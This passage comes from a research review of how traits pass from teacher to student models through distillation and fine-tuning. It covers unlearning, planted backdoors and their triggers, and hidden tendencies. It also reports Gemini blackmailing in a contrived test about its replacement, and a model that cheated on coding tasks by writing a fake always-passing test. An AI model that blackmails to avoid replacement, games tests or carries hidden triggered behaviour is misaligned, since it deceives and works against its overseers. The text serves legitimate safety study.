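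### Unlearn, add noise, distil

A developer who wants to remove knowledge from an existing model has no ideal model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. One of their unlearning methods trains the teacher to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on Korean text. A student with random starting weights then learns to match the teacher's soft labels on the original training text. The student learns English from the teacher's good predictions but can learn almost nothing useful from its Korean ones.

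With all three unlearning methods tested, the distilled student resisted retraining better than its teacher, and in some cases almost as well as a model that had never seen the forbidden data. Distillation protected the student less when the teacher had unlearned less well. The best arithmetic teacher kept 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and scored 1.3% on multiplication and division, the skills it was meant to forget. Another teacher, whose student was less protected, scored 62% and 6.8%.

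Training a student from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, has three steps:

1. Unlearn: suppress the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method.
2. Add noise: copy the unlearned model, shrink all of the copy's weights and add random numbers to them.
3. Distil: train the damaged copy to match the undamaged unlearned model, until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the retain set or has gone through the training text once.

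The second step changes the weights by

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ the scale of the noise. With $\alpha$ = 0.6 and $\beta$ = 0.1, a weight of 2 and a noise value of 0.5 give 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.83. If both settings are 1, nothing of the old model remains.

More damage made the knowledge harder to recover but increased the computing needed to repair the model. For Korean, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 helped noticeably, while the arithmetic models needed about 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO produced a model that resisted retraining as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% as much computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

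The results were less impressive when Lee and colleagues tried UNDO on a realistic task, removing knowledge about biological weapons and cyberattacks from Gemma 2 2B. They used an $\alpha$ of 0.25 and no noise. The knowledge came back more slowly than after unlearning alone, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between safety and general ability. The researchers suspect they trained the student too little, since the distillation text was only 0.015% of the size of the original pretraining data.

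*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that robust unlearning has to change the weights that the forgotten knowledge depends on and spare those that other abilities depend on. Large changes to the weights don't protect a model by themselves. UNDO damages all the weights alike and relies on distillation to restore only the abilities that the teacher still shows.

### Backdoors without the trigger in the data

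A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare word. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model and publish that model for others to use as a teacher. If the trigger never appears in the distillation prompts, the teacher behaves normally, and the student has no direct example of the backdoor to copy.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested six existing backdoors that made Llama 2 models answer harmful requests. They distilled each backdoored model, the teacher, into a clean Llama 2 7B Chat model, the student, using soft labels on the Alpaca instructions. With the trigger present, the teachers answered between 10.3% and 93.3% of harmful requests, and the students between 0.7% and 5.7%. The students answered nearly as many without the trigger (1.3% to 4.3%), so distillation had removed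 almost all of the backdoors' effect. But De Muri and colleagues showed that an attacker who expects distillation can make a backdoor that survives it.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* tested backdoors that made the teacher refuse ordinary requests when a trigger was present. Students picked up more of this behaviour from soft labels than from the teacher's text, although their training data contained no triggered refusals. Averaged over four triggers, students trained on the text refused 1.7% of triggered prompts, slightly below the 2.2% for untrained models. Students trained on soft labels refused 20.5%, and the highest rate for a single student and trigger was 85.5%.

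With that trigger, students that started from the teacher's base model refused 69.0% of the time in the Qwen family and 85.5% in Gemma, compared with 19.0% and 56.5% for smaller students. Shared weights may have helped, but the gap could also reflect the smaller students' lower capacity. The backdoor could still pass to a student with different starting weights.

The students picked up the teacher's tendency to refuse, but none repeated its refusal sentence word for word. A test that searched for that sentence would have found no backdoor, even in the student that refused 85.5% of the time. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found no inheritance from soft labels in three model families when the distillation data contained no triggers. However, it counted only answers that began with the teacher's exact refusal, so it could have missed backdoors that produced reworded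 refusals.

By contrast, the broader abilities tested in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* passed from teacher to student even through number lists. A small Qwen student's score on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, rose from 50.0% to 56.3% after training on lists from a teacher that had trained on the test's practice questions, while lists from an ordinary teacher lowered it to 47.4%. Most of the paper's results come from a single training run. Its proposed explanation is that general knowledge shifts the teacher's probabilities in many places, while a backdoor leaves them almost unchanged until the trigger appears.

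Even so, a backdoor can pass from teacher to student through number lists. Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, and in English otherwise. The teachers then wrote number lists, and the researchers kept the half most characteristic of each teacher. The students, which shared the teachers' base model, were trained on the teachers' probabilities for about 90,000 lists that contained no names or French.

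The teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with female names, and the students on 23.5%, a transfer ratio of about 0.25. Neither did so for male names. The students also answered in French for female names that their teachers had never trained on, so they had learned part of the general rule. The students' rate varied widely across the three training runs, from 15.0% to 38.8%.

Hard labels worked too, but required 50 times as much data. A student trained on 4.5 million of the teacher's lists reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training. It first answered a female name in French after about 3.4 million examples. The text-trained students in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* had only 3,000 examples, so they may have seemed immune partly because they had too little data.

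### Backdoors with the trigger in the data

Distillation prompts often come from public sources, and some could contain the trigger. If they do, the teacher shows its hidden behaviour, and the student learns from those answers like any others. Sumit and colleagues studied this case with teachers that refused ordinary requests containing a specific meaningless two-letter string. Of the 3,000 distillation prompts, 150 included the string, either at the end or at a random position.

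They also tested each model with six other two-letter strings, to see whether it responded to the trigger or to anything odd:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{refusal rate with the trigger} - \text{average refusal rate with the other strings}$$

A model that refuses 95% of the time with the trigger and 44% with the other strings has a selectivity of 51 percentage points. For comparison, the researchers trained students without a teacher, on the same prompts with human answers, except that the triggered prompts had the fixed refusal as their answer. The table gives average selectivity in percentage points.

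| Model family and trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random place | 45.0 | −2.6 | −1.2 |
| Qwen, end | 0.5 | 51.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama, random place | 61.2 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama, end | 29.4 | 91.0 | 88.6 |
| Gemma, random place | 85.8 | 53.7 | 9.8 |
| Gemma, end | 86.6 | 80.5 | 77.1 |

When the trigger came at the end, Llama and Gemma students acquired the backdoor almost as well from a clean teacher as from a backdoored one. They evidently learned it mostly from the 150 examples, so checking only the teacher would not have prevented it. Having a backdoored teacher made more difference when the trigger's position varied, and for the Qwen student, which was the smallest.

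The teacher's text accounted for most of the increase in the Qwen student's refusals. With the trigger at the end, the student refused about 10% of triggered prompts without a teacher, 62% after training on the teacher's text and 95% with soft labels added. The triggered examples were the same with and without the teacher's text, so the rise from 10% to 62% must come from the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student finds text from a related model easier to fit than human writing, which may leave it more capacity to learn the rare examples.

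A student's backdoor can also respond under different conditions from its teacher's. Qwen teachers trained with the trigger at the end of a request refused after almost any two-letter string, while their students refused after far fewer. Gemma teachers trained the same way also responded in 44% to 89% of cases when the trigger was in the middle of a request, but their students did so in only 10% to 14%. An auditor who tested only the middle position would wrongly conclude that distillation had nearly removed the backdoor.

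### Leaving hidden tendencies behind

If distillation can fail to pass on suppressed knowledge, it might also fail to pass on harmful aims that a model hides. On one view, pretraining teaches a model many possible characters, and later training selects the helpful assistant that users see. A new model trained only on that assistant's answers might learn that character and none of the others.

*AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a related proposal: developers would use the work of a capable model they distrust to train a weaker model that they are confident has no hidden aims. They could choose tasks on which the capable model behaves well and discard suspicious answers. Such filtering may be impossible in the capable model's original training. For example, if reinforcement learning rewards cheating on many tasks, removing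 those tasks could prevent the model from becoming capable.

Redwood Research calls such techniques "mildly to moderately promising" and gives several reasons they might fail. Some harmful answers may be too subtle for any filter to catch. Even harmless answers may contain enough information about the teacher for training to rebuild a similar internal structure in the student, including the hidden aims. Whatever made the teacher misaligned might also misalign the student, and any reinforcement learning after distillation could bring the problem back.

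Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, tested whether concealed tendencies pass to a student model. As teachers, they used 14 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each of which had a secret habit, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been further trained to deny it. They trained the original Llama model on soft labels from the teachers' answers to everyday instructions. They then asked each model about itself and counted how often it admitted the habit.

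When asked directly, the teachers admitted their habits 22% of the time on average and the students 65%. The student figure is the highest rate reached during training, but the researchers report that their conclusion doesn't depend on using the highest rate. Knowledge of the habits passed to the students more readily than the tendency to hide them. For some habits, admissions rose and then fell during training, perhaps because the students later learned to hide those habits.

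The students did not seem to depend on visible examples of a habit. One teacher became more cheerful as a conversation went on. Single answers can't show this habit, yet the teacher's student described it in over 80% of its replies. In a separate experiment with hard labels, removing every answer that showed a habit did not significantly change how often students admitted it. A student of a teacher with no secret habit rarely "admitted" one, except for two habits that a model might invent when pressed.

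These results suggest that distillation can pass on more than the character a teacher displays, at least when teacher and student share a base model. Students built on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B admitted the habits only 18% of the time. The test measured how the models described themselves, not whether they acted on the habits, so these students may have inherited less or may not have learned to describe what they inherited. The teachers also did not use strategic reasoning to hide their habits, as a capable misaligned model might. None of the students started from random weights, the case in which distillation worked best after unlearning.

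Prasanna and colleagues also tried to pass on a skill without a hidden preference. They trained a Llama student on mathematics solutions and everyday answers from a Qwen teacher with a favourite animal, after filtering out any mention of the animal. The student named the animal 34% of the time. Training on 1,000 examples 16 times, instead of 16,000 examples once, cut this to 2% without reducing the gain in mathematics. Having the student reword the teacher's answers cut it to 5%, but mathematics accuracy fell from 77% to 53%.

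Another approach was to tell the student during training that it loved the animal, and then remove that instruction for the test. The student could then learn to associate the preference with the instruction instead of adopting it. This worked well only when the instruction named the right animal, so it may do little against a tendency that the developers haven't discovered.

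## Traits passed between model generations at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Researchers who planted traits in models chose habits that were easy to count. In 2026, Google DeepMind and OpenAI investigated unwanted habits that had appeared in their own models without anyone planting them. Google DeepMind traced two of three habits in Gemini largely to the model that wrote the training answers. OpenAI traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins to a reward meant for one optional personality, but it published no experiment showing how the habit reached the next model.

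### Gemini after supervised fine-tuning

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (June 2026) compares two versions each of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. One is the production model, which has gone through every stage of training. The company's interpretability team made the other by applying only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the pretrained model, using Gemini's own SFT data.

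The team then ran both versions through several safety tests. In some, Gemini faced dilemmas, and another model judged whether it chose wrongly and whether it seemed to have detected that it was being tested. In others, the team counted unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless requests that look harmful. In a programming test, Gemini had to speed up an algorithm but could cheat instead. The team also collected both versions' answers to 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio. Automatic raters checked these answers for unwanted behaviour, but many of the cases they flagged were probably false alarms.

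The two versions scored very similarly throughout. Google DeepMind concludes that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together, and that later stages such as reinforcement learning add little. The team had not expected this and warns that the result may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

Readers of the post pointed out that, without scores for the model before SFT, the comparison can't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. They also noted that Gemini's reinforcement learning may do unusually little for safety, or the tests may miss what it changes.

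Most of the drop in OLMo 3's unsafe answers also came at SFT. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that SFT largely set the values that models expressed, and that preference training on widely used datasets then barely changed them. Preference training could override those values when it used pairs specially built so that the two responses differed much more in values.

If SFT has this much influence, the model that writes the SFT answers does too. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists this study and the one that followed it under "Deep Alignment", a line of safety research at Google DeepMind that aims to change the production models themselves.

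### Three hereditary traits

An obvious way to use this finding is to delete SFT answers that show an unwanted trait. The Gemini team found that such filtering often works surprisingly badly. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), Google DeepMind investigated the reasons with three "hereditary traits", which Gemini shows after SFT alone and which the team did not see in other models:

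- **Negative emotion.** The researchers repeatedly tell Gemini that its answer is wrong. Another model rates the intensity of the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
- **Date confusion.** Gemini doubts, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year is really 2026. The score is the share of 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026 in which it expresses this doubt.
- **Blackmail.** The score is the share of runs in which Gemini resorts to blackmail in a modified version of a well-known test. In the original, an AI agent with access to a company's email learns that it will be replaced and finds compromising information about the executive responsible. The researchers call the scenario highly contrived.

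Date confusion may not be very distinctive. In a quick test, a commenter on the Google DeepMind post found that two of Google's open Gemma models produced text doubting the date, but not much more than a Qwen model did. Every model's pretraining text ends before people use the model, so some doubt about a later date is unsurprising.

### Seven explanations for failed filtering

The team began with seven possible reasons why a trait might survive filtering.

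| Explanation | Why the trait survives |
|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter misses faint versions of the trait, and the student generalises from them to stronger ones. |
| Subliminal learning | Answers unrelated to the trait pass it to a student with the teacher's starting weights. |
| A character learned in pretraining | The pretraining text describes how Gemini behaves. Once SFT teaches the model that it is Gemini, it behaves as described. |
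| A character implied by the SFT answers | The remaining answers still fit an assistant with the trait better than one without it. |
| Gaps in the prompts | The SFT prompts don't settle how to behave in the test, so the model falls back on habits from pretraining. |
| Misleading prompts | Some prompts encourage the trait even if the answers to them are good, as training on nothing but trick questions might. |
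| Pretraining alone | The trait would appear after SFT on any data. |

The two explanations about characters assume that SFT selects among the characters a model learned in pretraining, and that it favours the kind of assistant that would plausibly have written all of the answers in the data. Deleting the worst answers would not help much if thousands of others were still typical of the same assistant.

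The explanations call for different remedies. A better filter could catch mild examples, and a teacher with different starting weights would prevent subliminal learning in its strict form. New prompts could fill gaps in the SFT data. If pretraining alone were responsible, no change to that data would help.

### Swapping prompts and answers

To narrow the list, the team compared two complete training pipelines. Gemini 3 Flash's pipeline produces a model with all three traits. The pipeline for Olmo 3, the openly documented model, uses a different base model, prompts and answers, and Olmo shows none of the traits after SFT. Its lack of blackmail may only reflect limited ability, however, because the possibility of blackmail almost never appeared in its written reasoning.

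The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and collected four sets of answers to them. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the first set, which Olmo had trained on. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the other three. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set. The prompts and the base model stayed the same, so any difference between the four resulting models came from the answers or from chance variation in training.

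Each outcome would rule out some explanations. If a trait appeared even with Olmo's prompts and answers, it would have to come from pretraining or from a gap in both sets of prompts. If it appeared with Gemini's answers to Olmo's prompts, Gemini's own prompts could not be necessary. If it appeared with Gemini's answers but not with Olmo's, the answers would have to be the cause.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Flash trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it trained on Olmo's data. When Kimi and GLM were the teachers, a student's scores also tended to be higher when its teacher's were higher, so the result doesn't depend on some peculiarity of Olmo's answers.

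The blackmail result also doesn't seem to come from a loss of ability. Flash recognised the opportunity for blackmail only slightly less often after training on Olmo's data than after training on the other sets. When it did recognise it, it was less likely than any of the other models to go through with the blackmail.

The students were not exact copies of their teachers, however. They doubted the date less often than their teachers did, but blackmailed more often.

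### Replacing answers and deleting prompts

The researchers next mixed answers from Gemini and Olmo at random. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the answers. Blackmail varied more between mixtures and seemed to emerge with fewer Gemini answers. Since neither trait required all the answers to come from Gemini, the researchers looked for the prompts responsible.

They chose four groups of prompts by guessing what might be relevant, and a fifth, the last in the list below, after a separate experiment on each part of Olmo's data. Another model sorted the answers. A prompt joined a group if either Gemini's answer or Olmo's had the feature in question:

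- The answer mentions a date (734 prompts).
- The answer plays a role (540 prompts).
- The answer mentions that the model might be in a simulation (2,327 prompts).
- The answer refuses the request (210 prompts).
- The answer refuses a request from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset within Olmo's data (89 prompts).

For most groups of prompts, they trained four models. The first used Olmo's answers to all the prompts outside the group and Gemini's answers to the prompts in it. The second used the same Olmo answers but left the group out. The other two had the same setups with Olmo and Gemini swapped.

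Date confusion depended on the source of the answers to the 734 prompts with dates, about 7% of the total. The trait appeared when Gemini answered only these prompts and Olmo's data supplied the other answers. It disappeared when Olmo's data supplied the answers to these prompts and Gemini answered the remaining 93% or so. But when the researchers deleted the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the others, the trait hardly weakened. Blackmail followed the same pattern with the 540 role-play prompts, about 5% of the total.

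An invented example shows how replacing answers can work when deleting them fails. Suppose a model's score for doubting the date is the sum of a general part, which depends on all its training answers, and a date part, which applies only to prompts about dates. Gemini's answers to other prompts set the general part at +2, and Olmo's set it at −2. Training on the date prompts then adjusts the date part until the total is +2 for Gemini's answers or −2 for Olmo's. Without the date prompts, the date part stays at zero, so a model trained on Gemini's other answers still scores +2.

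| Answers to date prompts | Answers to other prompts | General part | Date part | Total | Chance of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | −2 | +4 | +2 | 88% |
| Deleted | Olmo's | −2 | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | +2 | −4 | −2 | 12% |
| Deleted | Gemini's | +2 | 0 | +2 | 88% |

Deleting the date prompts leaves the model to generalise from everything else, while training on Olmo's answers teaches it what to do instead. The general part in this example could represent an assistant's character or many faint examples of the trait. The experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities, and Google DeepMind doesn't know which examples, or which features of them, pass on the traits despite filtering.

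Tracing a behaviour to its training data usually means estimating the effect of removing a few examples. If any large group of examples is enough to produce a trait, removing a few will change nothing, and removing most of them leaves a small dataset that the model may overfit. Replacing answers instead keeps every prompt, so the dataset stays the same size however many answers change. But replacement changes everything about an answer, including its length, tone and reasoning, so the experiment shows that the cause is in the replaced answers but not which feature of them is responsible.

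The explanation for blackmail is less certain than the one for date confusion. The researchers think that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, and that a student that learns to do the same will play along with the contrived test. But almost every group of prompts they tried affected blackmail, especially when they added a few Gemini answers to Olmo's data. Even Gemini's answers to the 89 WildGuardMix prompts, less than 1% of the data, raised the blackmail rate. Role-play answers were enough to pass on the trait, but other kinds of answer apparently could too. For date confusion, the other groups had no more effect than their size would suggest.

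### What the swaps rule out

The team takes these results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. The results are strong evidence against the form of subliminal learning in the theorem, which requires the same starting weights, but weaker evidence against hidden signals in general, since Draganov and colleagues found that planted preferences could pass between model families through ordinary text.

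The researchers also argue that if traits simply transferred, students would not end up below their teachers on one trait and above them on another. This argument is less convincing, because even when teacher and student share starting weights, the amount of transfer depends on the trait and the training inputs, as the experiments with image networks showed.

The results also fit poorly with the simplest version of the pretraining explanation, in which SFT merely teaches the student that it is Gemini and this switches on a single Gemini character. If that were right, the three traits should rise and fall together. Instead, date confusion depended mainly on answers that mentioned dates, many kinds of answer could pass on the tendency to blackmail, and negative emotion barely depended on the teacher. The student might still acquire several partly separate tendencies, or a character that varies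 with the kind of prompt.

Negative emotion fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's prompts with Olmo's, and it was then about the same whichever model wrote the answers. One possible reason is that Olmo's prompts rarely include situations like a user repeatedly rejecting answers, whether correct or not, so even an easily frustrated teacher has few chances to show frustration. Another is that Gemini's own SFT data contain prompts that provoke frustration. The base model also matters, since Gemini showed clearly more negative emotion than Olmo after both were trained on the same Olmo data.

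*Gemma Needs Help* (2026), the source of the test for this trait, found that Gemma models were also prone to expressing distress. Fine-tuning Gemma on calm answers did not reduce the trait, even on number puzzles like those in the training data, and one version of the method made it slightly worse. This fits the Gemini result, in which changing the SFT answers had little effect. Preference training did reduce the trait, which shows that a later stage of training can sometimes change a trait that SFT can't. However, it did not remove the trait completely. When the researchers started the preference-trained model's reply with highly distressed text, 38% of its continuations still scored at least 5 out of 10 for negative emotion.

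The swaps leave two main explanations for date confusion and blackmail. These behaviours may come from mild examples that a filter misses, or from a character implied by the answers as a whole. The team did not run the reverse experiment, in which another model answers Gemini's own SFT prompts, so it is unclear whether replacing 5% to 7% of the answers would work as well in the production pipeline. Outside researchers can study similar effects with the open models used in *open distillation of hereditary traits 1*.

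### Filtering Olmo's habits

In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested filtering on Olmo 3 7B. To keep costs down, they used LoRA and about 25,000 examples, or 1% of Olmo's SFT data. They chose seven behaviours that became more common after SFT, including bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

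The researchers used several methods to rank the training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour. One had a language model read every example, another used the student's activations, and a third estimated each example's influence from gradients. They then removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model, and compared it with one trained after removing the same number of examples at random.

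For most behaviours, targeted removal worked no better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feelings", yet removing the top 10% of examples didn't reduce how often the model told users their feelings were valid. Removing bold formatting from the training data didn't reduce the model's use of bold either.

Filtering can work well when a trait comes from a distinct and recognisable part of the data. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to 18.7% of general questions. Removing the 6,000 examples that a language model ranked worst reduced the rate to zero, while removing 6,000 at random reduced it only to 13.9%. The language model had found 97.3% of the risky advice.

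Most of Olmo's behaviours emerged in a model trained only on programming problems, although bold text and validating feelings were weaker. Refusal was the main exception. Filtering reduced it, and the model trained on programming problems acquired it only when the researchers added the examples most related to refusal. As in the distillation experiments on harmless tasks, a student needs examples of refusal to learn it, but can pick up much of an assistant's general manner without any relevant examples.

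Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failures. The model may learn the behaviours from faint signals spread through all the data, or it may already have learned an assistant character that includes them, which almost any SFT data would bring out. They lean towards the second explanation for Olmo. Before SFT, Olmo is trained further on 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, instructions and written reasoning, which already include many assistant-like answers. When the researchers started the pre-SFT model's reasoning with "Okay", most of the behaviours became more common, but refusal did not.

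They also repeated part of the experiment from a version of Olmo without that extra stage. Filtering then worked somewhat better, particularly for validating feelings, as the second explanation predicts, but the effect was smaller than they had expected. The small-scale training also limits the comparison with real products, because only 49% of the resulting model's answers counted as usable assistant replies, compared with 98% for the published Olmo model.

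This explanation fits the Gemini results less well. If Flash had already learned an assistant character in pretraining, that character should have appeared whichever model wrote the SFT answers, but date confusion and blackmail depended on the teacher. Traits can evidently survive filtering for different reasons in different models.

### The goblins in GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less serious trait that the company tracked through several releases. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher had noticed odd creature metaphors and asked the investigators to count them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%.

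The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses.

OpenAI then examined the reinforcement learning behind the personality. It used Codex, its programming agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for being Nerdy scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The reward was meant to encourage a playful style, but it unintentionally favoured creature metaphors.

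This explains the goblins in Nerdy conversations but not the ones elsewhere. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, though the absolute numbers could still differ greatly. For example, a rise from 1% to 5% of answers with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.05% without it would be fivefold in both cases. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

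OpenAI proposes that a feedback loop made the habit grow from one model to the next. In this loop, a reward makes a verbal habit more common, developers reuse some of the resulting answers as SFT data, and SFT strengthens the habit further. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

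OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, never offered the personality but still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did without it. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to keep creatures out of its answers. For later training, it removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words.

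The evidence is stronger for some steps in this history than for others.

| Step | What OpenAI measured | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward encouraged goblins | Answers with creature words scored higher in 76.2% of datasets | The reward caused the rise in Nerdy answers |
| The habit spread to other answers | Mentions rose in similar proportion without the Nerdy prompt | Nerdy training caused this rise too |
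| The habit entered later training data | GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many creature words | Reused outputs from models with the habit supplied them |
| GPT-5.5 inherited the habit | GPT-5.5 mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt | The SFT examples helped to cause this |

The last step matters most for inheritance, but there is another plausible explanation for it. GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the faulty reward, so the same reward could have encouraged the habit again. OpenAI could separate the two causes by training GPT-5.5 once with the creature examples and once with ordinary answers in their place, but it reports no such test.

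Outsiders had trouble finding the habit. Shortly before OpenAI's explanation appeared, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reported simple tests of five GPT models. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, while GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times. An open-ended question about fantasy and adventure produced goblins in only two of 50 conversations. The writer took these results as evidence that the habit did not come from training on human preferences, and suspected that programming tasks triggered it.

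Yet Arena, a site where people compare models, had found the creature words in its own traffic. Both findings can be true because the habit appeared mainly in metaphors in longer conversations, and a model can use goblins as metaphors without naming them when asked for a creature. Feng and colleagues saw something similar in student models that rarely named their teacher's favourite animal when asked directly but mentioned it in everyday answers.

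### Testing whether goblins spread

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested one of OpenAI's inferences in small open models. They generated thousands of answers that mentioned a goblin, fine-tuned models on these answers under different system prompts, and counted how often each model mentioned goblins under its training prompt and under other prompts.

How far the habit spread to other prompts depended on the training prompt. After training under unusual personas, models mentioned goblins in an average of 63.8% of answers under the training prompt but 0.4% under others. One of these training prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, for which the gap was 61.9 percentage points. By contrast, a Qwen model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others.

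The researchers explain this by proposing that a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt, and that training changes this character more when the prompt makes the model behave much as it would by default. Across the 60 Qwen models they trained, covering four behaviours, the habit stayed more confined the further a prompt moved the model's activations from their default state. The average correlation was 0.72 for the Qwen models and 0.59 for the Llama models.

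On its own, the result for the Nerdy prompt counts against OpenAI's account, but earlier training can change how far a habit spreads. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, after which it mentioned them in 40.2% of answers under a persona and 46.4% elsewhere. Training it again under that persona raised the rates to 72.8% and 68.0%. Something similar could have happened at OpenAI if a new model learned some goblin metaphors from its SFT data before a personality reward encouraged more of them.

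Reinforcement learning may also spread habits more easily than SFT. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a Qwen model for solving programming problems under a prompt that described it as an expert programmer. The model learned to cheat by writing a fake test that always passed. It did this in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. This supports OpenAI's claim that a behaviour rewarded under one prompt can appear under others, though an expert programmer is probably closer to a model's default character than a nerdy mentor is.

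The researchers largely prevented the spread by penalizing changes to the answers the model gave without a system prompt. In the Qwen model trained as a helpful assistant, the penalty cut the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%. A developer could use such a penalty to keep one personality's habits out of answers that later become training data.

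### An experiment and a case history

Google DeepMind's study is stronger evidence than OpenAI's that a teacher's answers pass on a trait. Its researchers changed the answers, kept the prompts and base model fixed, and measured the result in newly trained students. They also tried several teachers. OpenAI had only the history of its releases, in which the model, rewards, supervised fine-tuning data and available personalities all changed.

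OpenAI's evidence has its own advantages. It comes from the public's use of real products over about half a year, and counting the word "goblin" does not require judging whether an answer shows doubt or distress. The Gemini experiment was more artificial because it used 10,000 of another developer's prompts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stood in for whatever models had written Gemini's actual SFT answers. Blackmail in a contrived test may also be a poor predictor of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

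The Gemini results also raise a doubt about OpenAI's fix. OpenAI deleted examples with creature words, but similar filtering hardly affected date confusion or blackmail in Gemini, and other playful answers could still encourage the habit. Keeping those prompts and giving them plain answers would be closer to the method that worked. OpenAI also removed the reward, so fewer mentions of goblins in its next models would not show that the filtering had worked.

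## Natural traits passed between model families

Most of the evidence on Gemini came from a Google teacher and a Google student, which may share much of their pretraining text and design. Models from competing companies share less. Preferences for Ronald Reagan and Catholicism did pass between such models, but researchers had planted them by telling the teachers to favour them. In July 2026 the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy tested whether traits that nobody had planted would also pass between families. Conmy followed the design of Google DeepMind's Gemini experiments, which Engels and Nanda reported in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), but used open models that anyone can retrain.

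### Distress, blackmail and false denials

Conmy sampled 20,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, had a teacher with a known trait answer them, and used LoRA to fine-tune a student from another model family on the answers. In the experiment on negative emotion, generating the answers cost about $3 and training cost about $30.

The teacher in that experiment was Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. The student was a Qwen3.5 9B base model. Another model rated the training examples for negative emotion, and Conmy removed about 1,000 that scored at least 1 out of 10. The student still averaged 0.68 out of 10 in the distress test, more than a student trained on answers from Llama 3.1 70B. Its distress was much milder than Gemma's, and few of its replies scored above 4, although one student wrote "I am losing my mind" after longer training.

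Stricter filtering made little difference. Conmy combined several passes by the judge and removed nearly twice as many examples, but the average fell only to 0.63, a drop within the variation between training runs. Almost all of the extra examples had scored 1 or 2 at most, so the first filter had missed few strong ones.

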